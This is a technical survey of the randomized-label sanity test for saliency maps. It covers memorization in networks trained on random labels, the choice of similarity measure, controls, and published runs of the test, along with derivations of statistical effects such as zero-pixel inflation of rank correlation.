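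When all of the training labels were random, the subspaces were built from the true labels, which the network had never received. A fully connected network trained on random MNIST labels classified 9.8% of test digits correctly, but the probe on its last hidden layer classified 95% correctly. The probe reached 69% on Fashion-MNIST with a convolutional network, and 4% on CIFAR-100 with an AlexNet, where guessing gives 1%.

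The Fashion-MNIST network had fitted only 83% of its random labels, so it would not qualify as a permuted-label model. The MNIST network had fitted all of its random labels, but digits are easy to tell apart, and a probe can also do well on the features of an untrained network. Ketha and Ramaswamy checked this with randomly initialized networks. When they built the subspaces from true labels, the trained network outperformed the untrained one in at least one layer of every model tested. This suggests that training on random labels can add class information as well as preserve it.

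In some of their other experiments, the probe did no better on the trained network than on the untrained control. In one of these, with 80% of the MNIST labels redrawn at random, the trained network classified 32% of test digits correctly, while the probe reached about 83% using only the corrupted labels.

Anagnostidis and colleagues, by contrast, found that memorization without augmentation removed most class information from the deep layers of a ResNet-18. The two results come from different architectures, datasets and probes. Ketha and Ramaswamy did not train their ResNet-18 on fully random labels, and their convolutional network fitted only 40% of the random labels on CIFAR-10, so their results do not establish what happens in a convolutional network that has memorized random labels for photographs. They also compared several probes and found that different probes did best at different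 layers, so a poor result from one probe does not show that the information is gone.

### Random labels in ordinary networks

Conversely, networks trained on true labels contain the information needed to predict random ones. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with its correct labels. They also gave every training image a fixed random label and attached a second output layer, or head, to predict it. Only this head learned from the random labels, so they did not affect the rest of the network.

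By the end of training, this single-layer head predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. This required the network's features to distinguish individual training images, since nothing else connects an image with its random label. To check that the head was not memorizing the labels alone, Becker and colleagues froze the network at various stages of training and trained a new head from scratch each time. When the network still had its initial random weights, the new head failed to fit the random labels.

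Ketha and Ramaswamy got more mixed results with their geometric probe. The probe fit shuffled labels well using features from an AlexNet trained on the true CIFAR-100 labels, but not using features from a fully connected network trained on MNIST. They suggest that networks that generalize well are less able to memorize in this way.

The true-label model in the label test may therefore have memorized a lot about its training images too. Unlike the permuted-label model, it has also learned how inputs relate to labels. This is another reason to compare maps on held-out inputs, where what the true-label model has memorized about particular images should matter less.

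### Which layers memorize

A common view is that early layers learn general features and later layers memorize. Maini, Mozer and colleagues trace this view to 2021 work by Baldock and colleagues and by Stephenson and colleagues in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023). Baldock and colleagues applied a nearest-neighbour probe to each layer to find the earliest one from which it could predict an image's training label. For mislabelled images, this was one of the last few layers.

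Much of the evidence already described fits this view. When Anagnostidis and colleagues trained networks on random labels with augmentation, the labels became predictable only in the last layers. Without augmentation, the loss of class information grew with depth. Training on random labels lowered accuracy from 36.9% to 34.3% in the earliest layer they probed, and from 36.2% to 14.9% in the fourth. Becker and colleagues attached a head after every block of their transformer and found that almost no random labels were predictable after the first block, but many were after the later ones.

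Maini and colleagues disagree. They trained networks on data in which 10% of the labels were wrong, then reset one layer at a time to its state at an earlier epoch. Resetting one of the last layers to its state before the network had learned the wrong labels hardly reduced how often the network predicted those labels. In a second experiment, they reset a layer to its initial weights and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images, with the other layers frozen. For most layers of a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, including the last ones, the network again gave nearly all of the mislabelled images their wrong labels. The layer had not been trained on those images since its reset, so the information about their labels must have been elsewhere in the network.

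Maini and colleagues then switched off the most important individual units for a given image until its prediction changed. This took an average of 5.1 units for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one, counting each channel in a convolutional layer as one unit. The units were scattered over many layers. They conclude that memorization happens in small groups of units throughout the network.

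Part of the disagreement comes from the methods. A probe finds the layer at which a label becomes easy to predict, which may come well after the layers that contribute most to memorizing it. Resetting a layer tests whether the network's accuracy depends on that layer. But if several late layers contain the same information, resetting any one of them will reduce accuracy only slightly, even if memorization happens late.

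The training data also matter. In Maini and colleagues' main experiments, nine tenths of the labels were correct, so the network learned ordinary class features and memorized the exceptions. A permuted-label model has no correct labels to learn from except those the shuffle happened to leave in place. For fully random labels, the best evidence here comes from Maennel and colleagues and Anagnostidis and colleagues. It supports the common view that early layers remain general and later layers adapt most to the random labels. Both groups studied convolutional networks, so their findings may not apply to transformers.

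### Similar maps from shared features

Shared early features can make two maps alike without any fault in the attribution method. The gradient map shows how. Write the class score as $S_c(x) = h_c(Wx)$, where the rows $w_k$ of the matrix $W$ are the first-layer filters (in a convolutional network, each filter appears once for every position) and $h_c$ stands for the rest of the network. By the chain rule,

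$$\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x} = \sum_k v_k w_k, \qquad v_k = \frac{\partial h_c}{\partial (Wx)_k}$$

Every gradient map is thus a weighted sum of first-layer filters. If the two models' filters have the same statistics, as Maennel and colleagues found, the maps consist of similar pieces and may have a similar texture. But the weights $v_k$ come from the later layers, where the models differ most. Similar filters could therefore make the maps look alike even if their pixel rankings differ.

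Saliency maps for the true-label and permuted-label models can highlight the same pixels because both models receive the same image. Their edge-detecting filters respond at the same edges. Guided Backpropagation sends its signal only through active units, and GradCAM adds up feature maps, so both methods may highlight the same outline for the two models. That outline would be a correct explanation of each model if the permuted-label model does use outlines to tell its training images apart. This resembles the case of two fine-tuned models that inherited the same bird detectors, except that these two networks learned their common features separately.

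Augmentation should make this more likely, especially for GradCAM. If the permuted-label model fits the random labels only in its last layers, the feature maps that GradCAM uses may be nearly as informative about the true classes as those of the true-label model. The two models' GradCAM maps would then differ mainly in the weights on those feature maps.

None of these studies compared saliency maps between the two kinds of network, so the size of the effect on real maps is uncertain. But a researcher can measure how much class information the permuted-label model contains by running a nearest-neighbour probe with true labels on its features and on those of an untrained copy. For Anagnostidis and colleagues' ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the untrained network scored 40.6%. A permuted-label model that scores 12.4% has few useful class features left, while one that scores 76.2% shares many with a true-label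 model. A model with a low score may still share other kinds of features with a true-label model, such as edge detectors.

### Why one permuted-label model is a weak sample

Networks that memorize random labels differ so much on held-out images that a single one may not be typical. If each map explains the class its network predicts, maps from two of these networks will often explain different classes. Even with the class held fixed, the networks respond differently to the same image, and one of them may produce maps unusually close to those of the network trained on true labels.

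Comparing maps on more images does not solve this, because all of the comparisons involve the same permuted-label model. Suppose the average similarity to the true-label model's maps varies between permuted-label models with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{net}}$, and the similarity for single images varies around each model's average with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{img}}$. With $M$ permuted-label models and $N$ different images for each, the standard error of the overall average is

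$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{net}}^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{img}}^2}{MN}}$$

If $\sigma_{\text{net}} = 0.1$ and $\sigma_{\text{img}} = 0.2$, for example, one model and 1,000 images give a standard error of 0.10. Treating the 1,000 images as independent evidence would give 0.006, about sixteen times too small. Five models with 200 images each require the same number of comparisons but reduce the standard error to 0.045.

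Each additional model should have a new initialization and a new label permutation. Attri and Guth kept the random labels fixed, so their results show only the variation due to initialization, and a new permutation may add more. True-label models also vary from seed to seed, though apparently much less, and reference similarity accounts for that variation.

For small images, the extra models take little compute to train. Attri and Guth trained their 20 random-label networks in about 91 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, or under five minutes per network.

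## Comparing the maps

Once both networks are trained, the researcher has to choose the inputs, the output to explain and the measure of similarity. Any of these choices can change whether the same attribution method passes the test.

### Training or held-out inputs

The permuted-label model has memorized a label for nearly every training image but has none to recall for a held-out image.

Held-out inputs are the better default because people usually want explanations for new inputs, such as the next patient's scan. Adebayo and colleagues show their example maps for a digit from the MNIST test set. Held-out inputs also weaken an objection from an anonymous reviewer of their paper, who suggested that the features that help to classify an image, such as outlines, may also help to memorize it. The network has not memorized the held-out images, but the objection still partly applies because the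 network processes them with the features it used for memorizing.

Comparing maps on training inputs instead tests whether the method distinguishes recalling an image from classifying it. Researchers interested in that question should run this comparison separately and exclude images whose labels the permuted-label model did not fit. At the 95% threshold, these can be up to one in twenty training images.

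### Which output to explain

A classifier with ten classes computes ten scores for every image, and most attribution methods can produce a map for each score. Adebayo and colleagues define their maps for "a particular class" but do not specify which class they used in the label test, though there are three obvious candidates.

| Class explained | Available for held-out inputs? | What the comparison measures |
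|---|---|---|
| The input's true class, in both models | Yes | How the map for one output changes when its label no longer means anything |
| The class that the shuffle assigned, in both models | No | How evidence for a memorized label differs from the true-label model's evidence for the same class |
| Each model's own prediction | Yes | How much the explanations that a user would see differ |

Explaining the true class in both models is the cleanest choice. For a photograph of a bird, both maps then explain the "bird" score. In the true-label model, this score depends on what birds look like, while in the permuted-label model it depends on whatever separates an arbitrary tenth of the training images from the rest. A method that shows the input-label relationship should produce different maps for the two models.

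If each map explains its own model's prediction, the comparison changes both the model and, usually, the class being explained. With ten balanced classes, the two models agree on only about 10% of held-out images. For the other 90%, the maps explain different classes and might well differ even if they came from the same network. A method can therefore look sensitive to the training labels when it is only sensitive to the choice of class. To check for this, the researcher can compute maps for two different classes from the true-label model alone. If these maps differ as much as the maps in the test, the change of class is enough to explain the result.

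The problem is easiest to see with two classes. The probability of "healthy" is 1 minus the probability of "sick", so the gradient map for one is the negative of the map for the other. Suppose a method produces identical "sick" maps for the true-label and permuted-label models, and so fails the test completely. If each map instead explains its model's own prediction, the signed correlation between the two maps is 1 for patients on whom the models agree and −1 for the rest. The models agree about half the time, so the average correlation is about 0 and the method seems to pass. Comparing the "sick" maps from both models would give the correct correlation of 1.

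Another option is to compute maps for every class, compare "bird" with "bird" and "truck" with "truck", and average the similarities. This takes more computation but is practical for a small number of classes. Gupta and Arora's (2019) attribution method already computes a map for every label, then uses competition among the maps to remove less relevant pixels.

The researcher must also decide whether to explain the raw class score $S_c$, which Adebayo and colleagues use, or the probability $p_c$ that the network computes from all the scores with the softmax function. Their gradients are related by

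$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial S_j}{\partial x}\right)$$

The probability map contains only what favours class $c$ over the others. The score map can also contain a part common to all classes, which does not affect the prediction. But when a network gives one class a probability close to 1, the probability gradient is tiny, and rounding may turn much of the map into zeros. Either choice is defensible, as long as it is the same for both models.

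### Scaling, signs and similarity measures

Adebayo and colleagues scale each map to the range from −1 to 1. This is safe if they divide by the largest absolute score, which keeps zero at zero. Shifting the map as well can corrupt the absolute rank correlation. For example, dividing the scores −3, 0 and 1 by 3 gives −1, 0 and 0.33, so the middle pixel still matters least. Stretching the scores linearly so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1 gives −1, 0.5 and 1. The first and last pixels now appear equally important, and the middle one, which had no effect, scores 0.5.

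Any scaling discards the overall size of the scores. The permuted-label model may have much larger gradients than the true-label model because the function it has memorized is rougher, and scaled maps would not show this. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) measures the change in a map's total size separately from the movement of scores from one place to another. The dominant kind of change varied between the networks it examined. In the label test, it is enough to record the ratio of the two maps' total absolute scores alongside their similarity.

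Measures can disagree sharply on the same pair of maps. Rank correlation is 1 between a map and a copy with every score doubled. SSIM, if its small constants are negligible and the average score in the window is not zero, is only

$$\frac{2 \cdot 1 \cdot 2}{1^2+2^2} \times \frac{2 \cdot 1 \cdot 2}{1^2+2^2} = 0.64$$

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) gives a real example from the parameter randomization test. With random weights in the last three layers of a VGG16 network, one attribution method produced maps that had a signed rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56. HOG similarity was about 0.99. This measure divides each map into cells, counts the edge directions in each cell (a histogram of oriented gradients), and correlates the counts. The order of the pixels hardly changed, so the low SSIM must come mainly from the sizes of the scores.

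Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves and not their ranks, is another common choice. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) computed both the Pearson and rank correlations between its maps before and after randomizing a network's weights, and the Pearson correlation was higher. A few very high scores can dominate a Pearson correlation, while rank correlation gives the many unimportant pixels as much influence as the important ones.

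People mostly notice the brightest regions of a heat map. For networks that judge whether images are authentic, *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) measures how much two maps overlap in their top 5%, 15% and 25% of pixels. The overlap is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in either. If the top pixels were chosen at random, the overlap for a top share $k$ would be about $k/(2-k)$, which is 0.03 for the top 5% and 0.14 for the top 25%.

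The number of independent scores matters too. Two unrelated lists of $n$ scores have a rank correlation of 0 on average, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. A GradCAM map has 14 by 14 scores, so the standard deviation is 0.07. Enlarging the map to 224 by 224 pixels appears to reduce it to 0.004, but the enlarged map contains no more information, so it is better to compare the small grids directly. For pixel-level maps, a researcher can average the scores over blocks of different sizes and check whether the result holds. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* does this for its own maps with grids from 8 by 8 to 32 by 32.

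Rank correlation is undefined when every pixel in a map has the same score, because there is no order to compare. This happened in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, where the maps of one network became nearly constant after randomization. In the label test, GradCAM can produce an all-zero map because it removes negative scores. Counting these cases as a correlation of 0 would make the method look more sensitive, and leaving them out without comment would hide a real difference between the networks, so the results should include the number of such cases.

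### How zero pixels inflate the absolute rank correlation

Gradient times input gives every black pixel a score of 0, whatever the network has learned. Once the scores are replaced by their absolute values, these pixels tie for the lowest rank in both maps, and the ties alone can produce a very high rank correlation.

Two four-pixel maps can show the effect. Suppose the absolute scores are 0, 0, 2 and 5 in the first map and 0, 0, 4 and 1 in the second. Tied pixels share the average of their ranks, so the ranks are 1.5, 1.5, 3 and 4 in the first and 1.5, 1.5, 4 and 3 in the second. The maps order the non-zero pixels in opposite ways, yet their rank correlation is 0.78.

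A short calculation, which is not in the 2018 paper, gives the size of the effect in a large image. Let a share $q$ of the pixels be zero. Assume that the two networks' gradients are unrelated, that each sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, and that the ranks of the non-zero pixels in one map are independent of their ranks in the other. Divide all ranks by the number of pixels, so they run from 0 to 1.

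1. The zero pixels occupy the ranks from 0 to $q$ and all get the average, $q/2$.
2. The non-zero pixels are spread evenly over the ranks from $q$ to 1, with an average of $(1+q)/2$. The two groups' averages therefore differ by exactly 1/2.
3. Among the non-zero pixels the ranks are independent, so the covariance between the maps comes only from the difference between the groups. It is $q(1-q) \times (1/2)^2 = q(1-q)/4$.
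4. The variance of the ranks within each map contains the same term plus the spread of the non-zero pixels, $(1-q) \times (1-q)^2/12$.

Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

$$\rho_{\text{abs}} = \frac{q(1-q)/4}{q(1-q)/4 + (1-q)^3/12} = \frac{3q}{3q + (1-q)^2}$$

| Share of zero pixels | Absolute rank correlation | Signed rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0 |
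| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |

The signed correlation is 0 because the zero pixels are now in the middle of the ranking, between the negative and positive scores. They all have the average rank, so they add nothing to the covariance. Each non-zero pixel is equally likely to be above or below them in either map.

Statistical work on data with many zeros confirms the formula. Arends, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data*, derive a version of Spearman's correlation in which the zeros contribute

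$$3(p_{11}p_{00} - p_{10}p_{01})$$

Here $p_{00}$ is the share of pixels that are zero in both maps, $p_{11}$ is the share that are non-zero in both, and $p_{10}$ and $p_{01}$ are the shares that are zero in only one. When the maps share their zeros, $p_{00} = q$, $p_{11} = 1-q$ and the other two are 0, so the term is $3q(1-q)$. The largest value this version can reach is $1-q^3$. Dividing the term by this maximum gives the formula above, because $1-q^3 = (1-q)(3q+(1-q)^2)$.

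Because of the same term, zeros inflate the correlation only if they coincide more often than chance. If the zeros of one map fall independently of those of the other, $p_{11}p_{00}$ equals $p_{10}p_{01}$ and the term is zero. The zeros that GradCAM creates by removing negative scores therefore inflate the correlation only if the two models' maps tend to have them in the same places.

Assuming that the non-zero pixels have independent ranks makes the estimate too low, if anything, because a bright pixel multiplies the gradient by a larger number than a grey one in both maps. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (Arends, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general formula that allows for dependent ranks. If the rank correlation between the two maps is $r$ over the non-zero pixels, the numerator becomes $3q + r(1-q)^2$.

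An image without zeros also has this problem, but to a lesser extent. If brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the two gradients are independent normal noise, a numerical calculation gives an absolute rank correlation of about 0.4, purely because both maps contain the same image.

Adebayo and colleagues note that the effect is especially prominent for MNIST, where the background is zero. Most of a digit image is background, so 0.8 is a plausible value of $q$, but one line of code can count the zeros in the images the test uses. They should be counted after preprocessing, because if the program subtracts the average brightness from every pixel, black becomes a negative constant and the ties disappear, though the strokes may still get larger factors than the background. The reviewer who raised the point about memorization also objected to the special role of zero. In MNIST, zero means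 the absence of a stroke, but in a photograph there is no obvious reason to treat black differently from grey or white.

### Multiplying an image by two random vectors

To isolate the influence of the input, Adebayo and colleagues took an image $x$ and drew two random vectors $u$ and $v$ to stand in for gradients, using both normal and uniform noise. They compared $x \odot u$ with $x \odot v$ on all their similarity measures as the noise increased. The image dominated the product even when the random vectors changed drastically. They concluded that methods that approximate gradient times input could be returning mostly the input whenever the gradients are noisy.

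The reviewed version took its evidence for this from MNIST, and the reviewer expected that large enough noise would change the rank correlation on ImageNet. The final paper used ImageNet images. The calculation without zeros suggests that some absolute correlation should remain in photographs, though much less than in MNIST. It also suggests that the strength of the noise should not matter if the two vectors are independent and have mean zero, because multiplying $u$ by ten changes every score but leaves the ranks the same.

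A researcher can correct for the shared input in several ways. The simplest is to compute the rank correlation over the non-zero pixels only, which removes the ties but not the shared brightness. Dividing the map by the input, wherever the input is not zero, removes both. For Integrated Gradients, *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) similarly separates the averaged gradient from the factor $x - \bar{x}$, which does not depend on the network's parameters and is equal to the image when the baseline is black. Comparing the averaged gradients shows whether the network's contribution has changed. The result for the full map still matters to users if that is the map they will see.

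### Controls without a trained network

To calibrate their measures, Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with normally distributed noise. The average similarities were −0.0005 for signed rank correlation, 0.0003 for absolute rank correlation, −0.0016 for HOG and 0.0003 for SSIM. Two random masks were about as dissimilar, except that uniform noise had a HOG similarity of 0.078. So noise alone does not produce a high value on any of these measures. They did not repeat the calibration on the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images used for the label test.

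This control sets the floor too low for methods that multiply by the input. When Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient-times-input maps with random masks, the absolute rank correlation was 0.001, as expected, since only the gradient-times-input maps contained the image. In the label test, both maps contain it, so a better floor is the similarity of $x \odot u$ and $x \odot v$ for the same test images, which could be 0.98 on digits.

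An edge detector is the opposite control. It sees no network, so its map of an image is the same for both models and its similarity is exactly 1. Running it through the same code as the attribution methods is a quick way to catch errors. It is also useful to compare each model's maps with the edge map. If $r_{ab}$ is the correlation between the two models' maps, and $r_{ae}$ and $r_{be}$ are their correlations with the edge map, the partial correlation

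$$r_{ab \cdot e} = \frac{r_{ab} - r_{ae}\,r_{be}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ae}^2)(1-r_{be}^2)}}$$

estimates the similarity that edges do not explain. With invented values of 0.6 for $r_{ab}$ and 0.7 for the other two, it is 0.22, so most of the similarity would be due to edges. That alone does not count against the method, because both networks may really use edges.

Low similarity can also result from noise in the maps. Binder et al. (2022) found that uninformative maps made from random noise easily get good scores in the parameter randomization test, which therefore favours methods with noisy maps. The label test favours them for the same reason. Comparing the true-label model's maps with those of a second true-label model reveals the problem, because a noisy method will produce dissimilar maps there too.

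### Reference similarity

Two networks trained on the same true labels with different random seeds do not have identical maps, because differences in initial weights and in the order of the training data are enough to change them (*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, 2025). The similarity between the two networks' maps is the reference similarity, and it varies too much between methods and tasks to assume a value. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) found considerable differences between the maps of two independently trained Inception v3 networks for every method it tried. By contrast, *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* trained ten networks of each architecture and found that their GradCAM maps were highly consistent. The maps of LIME, a method that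 fits a simple linear model to the network's responses to altered copies of an image, had an average Pearson correlation of about 0.85.

The true-label and permuted-label models should also have different seeds. Otherwise, unlike the reference pair, they would share initial weights, which could make their maps look too similar.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method has a similarity of 0.6 in the label test and a reference similarity of 0.95. A new seed then hardly changes the maps, but shuffling the labels changes them a lot. The maps therefore depend on what the network learned from the labels, even though 0.6 sounds fairly high. The remaining similarity could come from the image, the architecture or features that both networks learned.

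Suppose the maps from a network trained on the true labels and one trained on shuffled labels have a similarity of 0.6. If the maps from two networks trained on the true labels with different seeds also have a similarity of 0.6, shuffling the labels changes the maps no more than a new seed does. The test has then found no dependence on the labels, though 0.6 might have counted as a pass if it had been compared with an ideal of 1. Either the saliency method is noisy, or networks trained on the true labels use different features from one seed to the next. In the second case, the maps could be accurate and still not show the effect of shuffling.

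The floor can matter as much as the reference. If two maps made by multiplying the image by random vectors already have a similarity of 0.58, almost none of a test similarity of 0.6 comes from the networks.

Both similarities need an estimate of error. Three true-label and three permuted-label models give three reference pairs and nine test pairs. These twelve pairs are not independent, because each network appears in several of them. The variation between networks determines how large the difference between the two similarities must be to be meaningful.

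### Two permuted-label models

The last control is a second permuted-label model, trained with its own seed and its own shuffle of the labels. Neither permuted-label model has learned the relationship between inputs and labels, so any similarity between their maps must come from something else. For example, map similarity might be 0.95 for two true-label models, and 0.6 both for two permuted-label models and for one model of each kind. Then 0.6 is the similarity the maps have without that relationship, and the other 0.35 appears only when both models have learned it. If the maps from two permuted-label models are much less similar to each other than to the true-label model's maps, the test needs more permuted-label models.

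Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) ran a comparison of this kind on text in *Explanation Bias is a Product*. They gave random labels to short sequences of random words or punctuation marks, and fine-tuned two language models, BERT and ModernBERT, on them with ten seeds each. The networks performed at chance on test data, as expected, though this does not establish that they had memorized their training labels. The researchers then recorded where in each sequence the highest-scoring word or mark was for six attribution methods. Even though the labels were random, the methods systematically favoured certain positions. In ModernBERT, for example, the plain gradient strongly favoured the beginning of the text. Both models were pretrained, so some of these biases may come from their earlier training rather than from the attribution methods.

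Their procedure also shows why the order of averaging matters. They pooled the positions over all test sequences and compared the resulting distributions between seeds, rather than comparing explanations input by input. Ten programs that chose positions at random would look almost identical by this measure, because their distributions would all be nearly even. But random saliency maps look completely different from each other when compared image by image. The label test should therefore compare the two maps of each input first and then average the similarities.

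### What to report

Another researcher can interpret and repeat the comparison only if the published result includes:

- the inputs: how many there were, whether they were held out, and the share of exact zeros after preprocessing
- the output explained, and whether it was a raw score or a probability
- the resolution of the maps, how colour channels were combined, and any scaling
- the signed and absolute rank correlations, the treatment of ties, the number of maps without a defined correlation, and any other measures
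- the number of true-label and permuted-label models, their seeds and shuffles, and their training and held-out accuracy
- the similarity of every kind of pair (two true-label models, one of each, two permuted-label models), with the variation between networks
- the results for random masks, for the image multiplied by random vectors if the method multiplies by the input, and for an edge detector.

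A histogram of the similarities for individual images is a useful addition to their average. An average of 0.6 could mean that every pair of maps is moderately similar, or that 60% of the pairs are identical and the rest are unrelated.

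## What published runs of the test found

Adebayo and colleagues introduced the test in 2018. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, and Barkan, Caciularu and colleagues (2021), in *GAM*, later applied it to their own attribution methods. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* extended it to text, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* extended it to networks that locate objects in images. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024), in *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, applied it to saliency maps that come with uncertainty estimates.

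| Run | Network and data | Fit to the random labels | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues | Convolutional and fully connected networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Over 95% | Rank correlations and example maps |
| Gupta and Arora | AlexNet on MNIST | Over 98% | One digit, by eye |
| Barkan and colleagues | LeNet-5 on MNIST | Not reported | One digit, by eye |
| *Investigating Sanity Checks* | A digit classifier on MNIST; BERT on film reviews | Not reported | Example maps, by eye |
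| *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* | SSD-VGG16 on sonar images of marine debris | 80% mean average precision | Example maps, by eye |
| Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye | Small convolutional network on CIFAR-10; small fully connected network on house prices | Not reported | SSIM for images, size of the uncertainty for prices |

None of the six published runs includes a reference similarity, so it is hard to tell how much of any change in the maps comes from randomizing the labels and how much from training a second network.

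### The 2018 experiments

Adebayo and colleagues ran the label test with two small networks, each on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. One had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, followed by a hidden layer of 1,024 units. The other was fully connected, with hidden layers of 2,500 and 1,500 units. Trained on the true MNIST labels, the networks classified 99.2% and 98.7% of test digits correctly, respectively. The researchers did not run the test on ImageNet, so the bird and dog photographs in the paper illustrate other experiments.

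The paper presents the rank correlations as bar charts and describes the results in words. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. The regions GradCAM highlighted also changed and became more disconnected. In the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, many scores changed sign, but the shape of the digit remained clearly visible. Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Someone who saw only the maps from the permuted-label model could have taken them for sensible explanations.

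The formulas for these methods help explain the pattern of signs. Pixel values in MNIST are never negative, so a gradient-times-input score takes the sign of the gradient, which retraining can reverse. Guided Backpropagation makes reversals harder. Its map, like the gradient map, is a weighted sum of first-layer filters, $\sum_k v_k w_k$, but it discards negative signals at every ReLU, so each weight $v_k$ is zero or positive. Retraining can change the filters and the sizes of these weights, but it can't make a weight negative.

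To explain why outlines survive, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 by 3 filter $w$. The network applies the filter at every position, passes the results through a ReLU and adds them up. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's output is at least zero and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform part of the image, all nine values of $a$ are the same, so neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. Near an edge, the filter may be active at some positions and inactive at others, which gives the pixels there different gradients. The edge can therefore show up in the map for many different filters, including those of a permuted-label model. The researchers suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they did not prove it.

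The paper's abstract states that some methods are independent of both the model and the process that generated the data, but the evidence for the claim about the data is weaker. To test the claim about the model, the researchers randomized the weights of both small networks, an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet (randomized in 17 steps), and an Inception v4 trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed in any of them. The researchers tested the claim about the data only on the two small networks, using two sets of small grey images, and the Guided Backpropagation maps did change. The paper also lists Guided GradCAM among the methods that fail its checks, but its written results for the label test do not mention that method.

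The parameter test gives the claim some indirect support. The true-label and permuted-label models have the same architecture and differ only in their weights, so if a method's maps didn't depend on the weights, shuffling the labels couldn't change them. But Guided Backpropagation's maps visibly change in the label test, so they depend at least partly on the weights, and this argument can't establish that they are fully independent of the labels. A more cautious conclusion is that the maps change when the labels are shuffled, but on digits they remain plausible enough to mislead.

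### Separating the image from the network's contribution

The digit in an Integrated Gradients map could come from the network or from the method's multiplication by the image. *Investigating Sanity Checks* tested this by computing maps on MNIST with and without the factor $x - \bar{x}$. When the network was trained on randomized labels, the maps with the factor still showed the digit, while those without it looked random, with almost no visible structure. Adding SmoothGrad made no difference. The comparison was by eye, but it supports the view that the digit in the 2018 maps came mostly from the image.

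Gupta and Arora kept the multiplication by the input and tried another way to remove its effects. They had noticed that when a network classifies a handwritten 3, the 3 is visible in the gradient-times-input maps for all ten classes. Pixels that support every class can't explain why the network chose one class over the others, so Gupta and Arora made the classes compete for pixels.

For this they needed scores that they could compare between classes. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the image by a positive number $\lambda$ multiplies every class score by the same number, so $S_c(\lambda x) = \lambda S_c(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\lambda$ and setting $\lambda = 1$ gives

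$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i} = S_c(x)$$

The pixel scores for a class add up to the class score, so each one can be treated as its pixel's contribution to that score. With bias terms, the sums no longer match the class scores exactly, but they still rose roughly in line with them for one randomly chosen image in a VGG-19.

In the resulting method, Competitive Gradient ⊙ Input, a pixel keeps a positive score for the chosen class only if no other class gives it a higher score, and a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. All other pixels are set to 0. For example, a pixel that scores 0.3 for "3" and 0.5 for "8" is set to 0 in the map for "3".

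Gupta and Arora argue that competition should leave the map almost blank when the gradients are random. Each of the $k$ classes is then equally likely to give a pixel its highest score. Competition keeps the pixel only if the chosen class gives the highest score, so the pixel becomes 0 with probability $1 - 1/k$, or 90% for ten classes.

This estimate leaves out the pixels that survive because the chosen class gives them the lowest negative score. Suppose the $k$ scores are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. The chosen class has the highest score with probability $1/k$, and the highest score is positive unless all $k$ are negative, which has probability $2^{-k}$. The same reasoning applies to the lowest score, so the total probability of survival is

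$$\frac{2}{k}\left(1 - 2^{-k}\right)$$

For ten classes, this is about 20%, twice the original estimate. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it is 0.2%, so the conclusion that the map becomes nearly blank still holds there.

Gupta and Arora expect more of the map to survive in a network trained on true labels. The chosen class often scores two to four times as high as the others, and its pixel scores must add up to that larger total. Different classes also tend to rely on different pixels. If each class concentrates its scores on an unrelated 20% of the pixels, two classes compete for only $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$ of all pixels.

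The argument about random gradients fits the parameter test better than the label test, because a permuted-label model has trained weights. Attri and Guth found that such networks can make confident predictions even on held-out images. The predicted class may then score much higher than the others, as in a true-label model, and its pixels could survive the competition for the same reason. Whether the map goes blank may depend on whether it explains the predicted class or the true one, and Gupta and Arora do not specify which they used in the label test.

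One published run used an AlexNet adapted to grey images and trained on permuted MNIST labels. The published maps are for a single handwritten 3. The digit was still visible with gradient times input, but competition removed it. No similarity score was reported, so the example shows that competition can remove the image's shape but not how reliably it does so.

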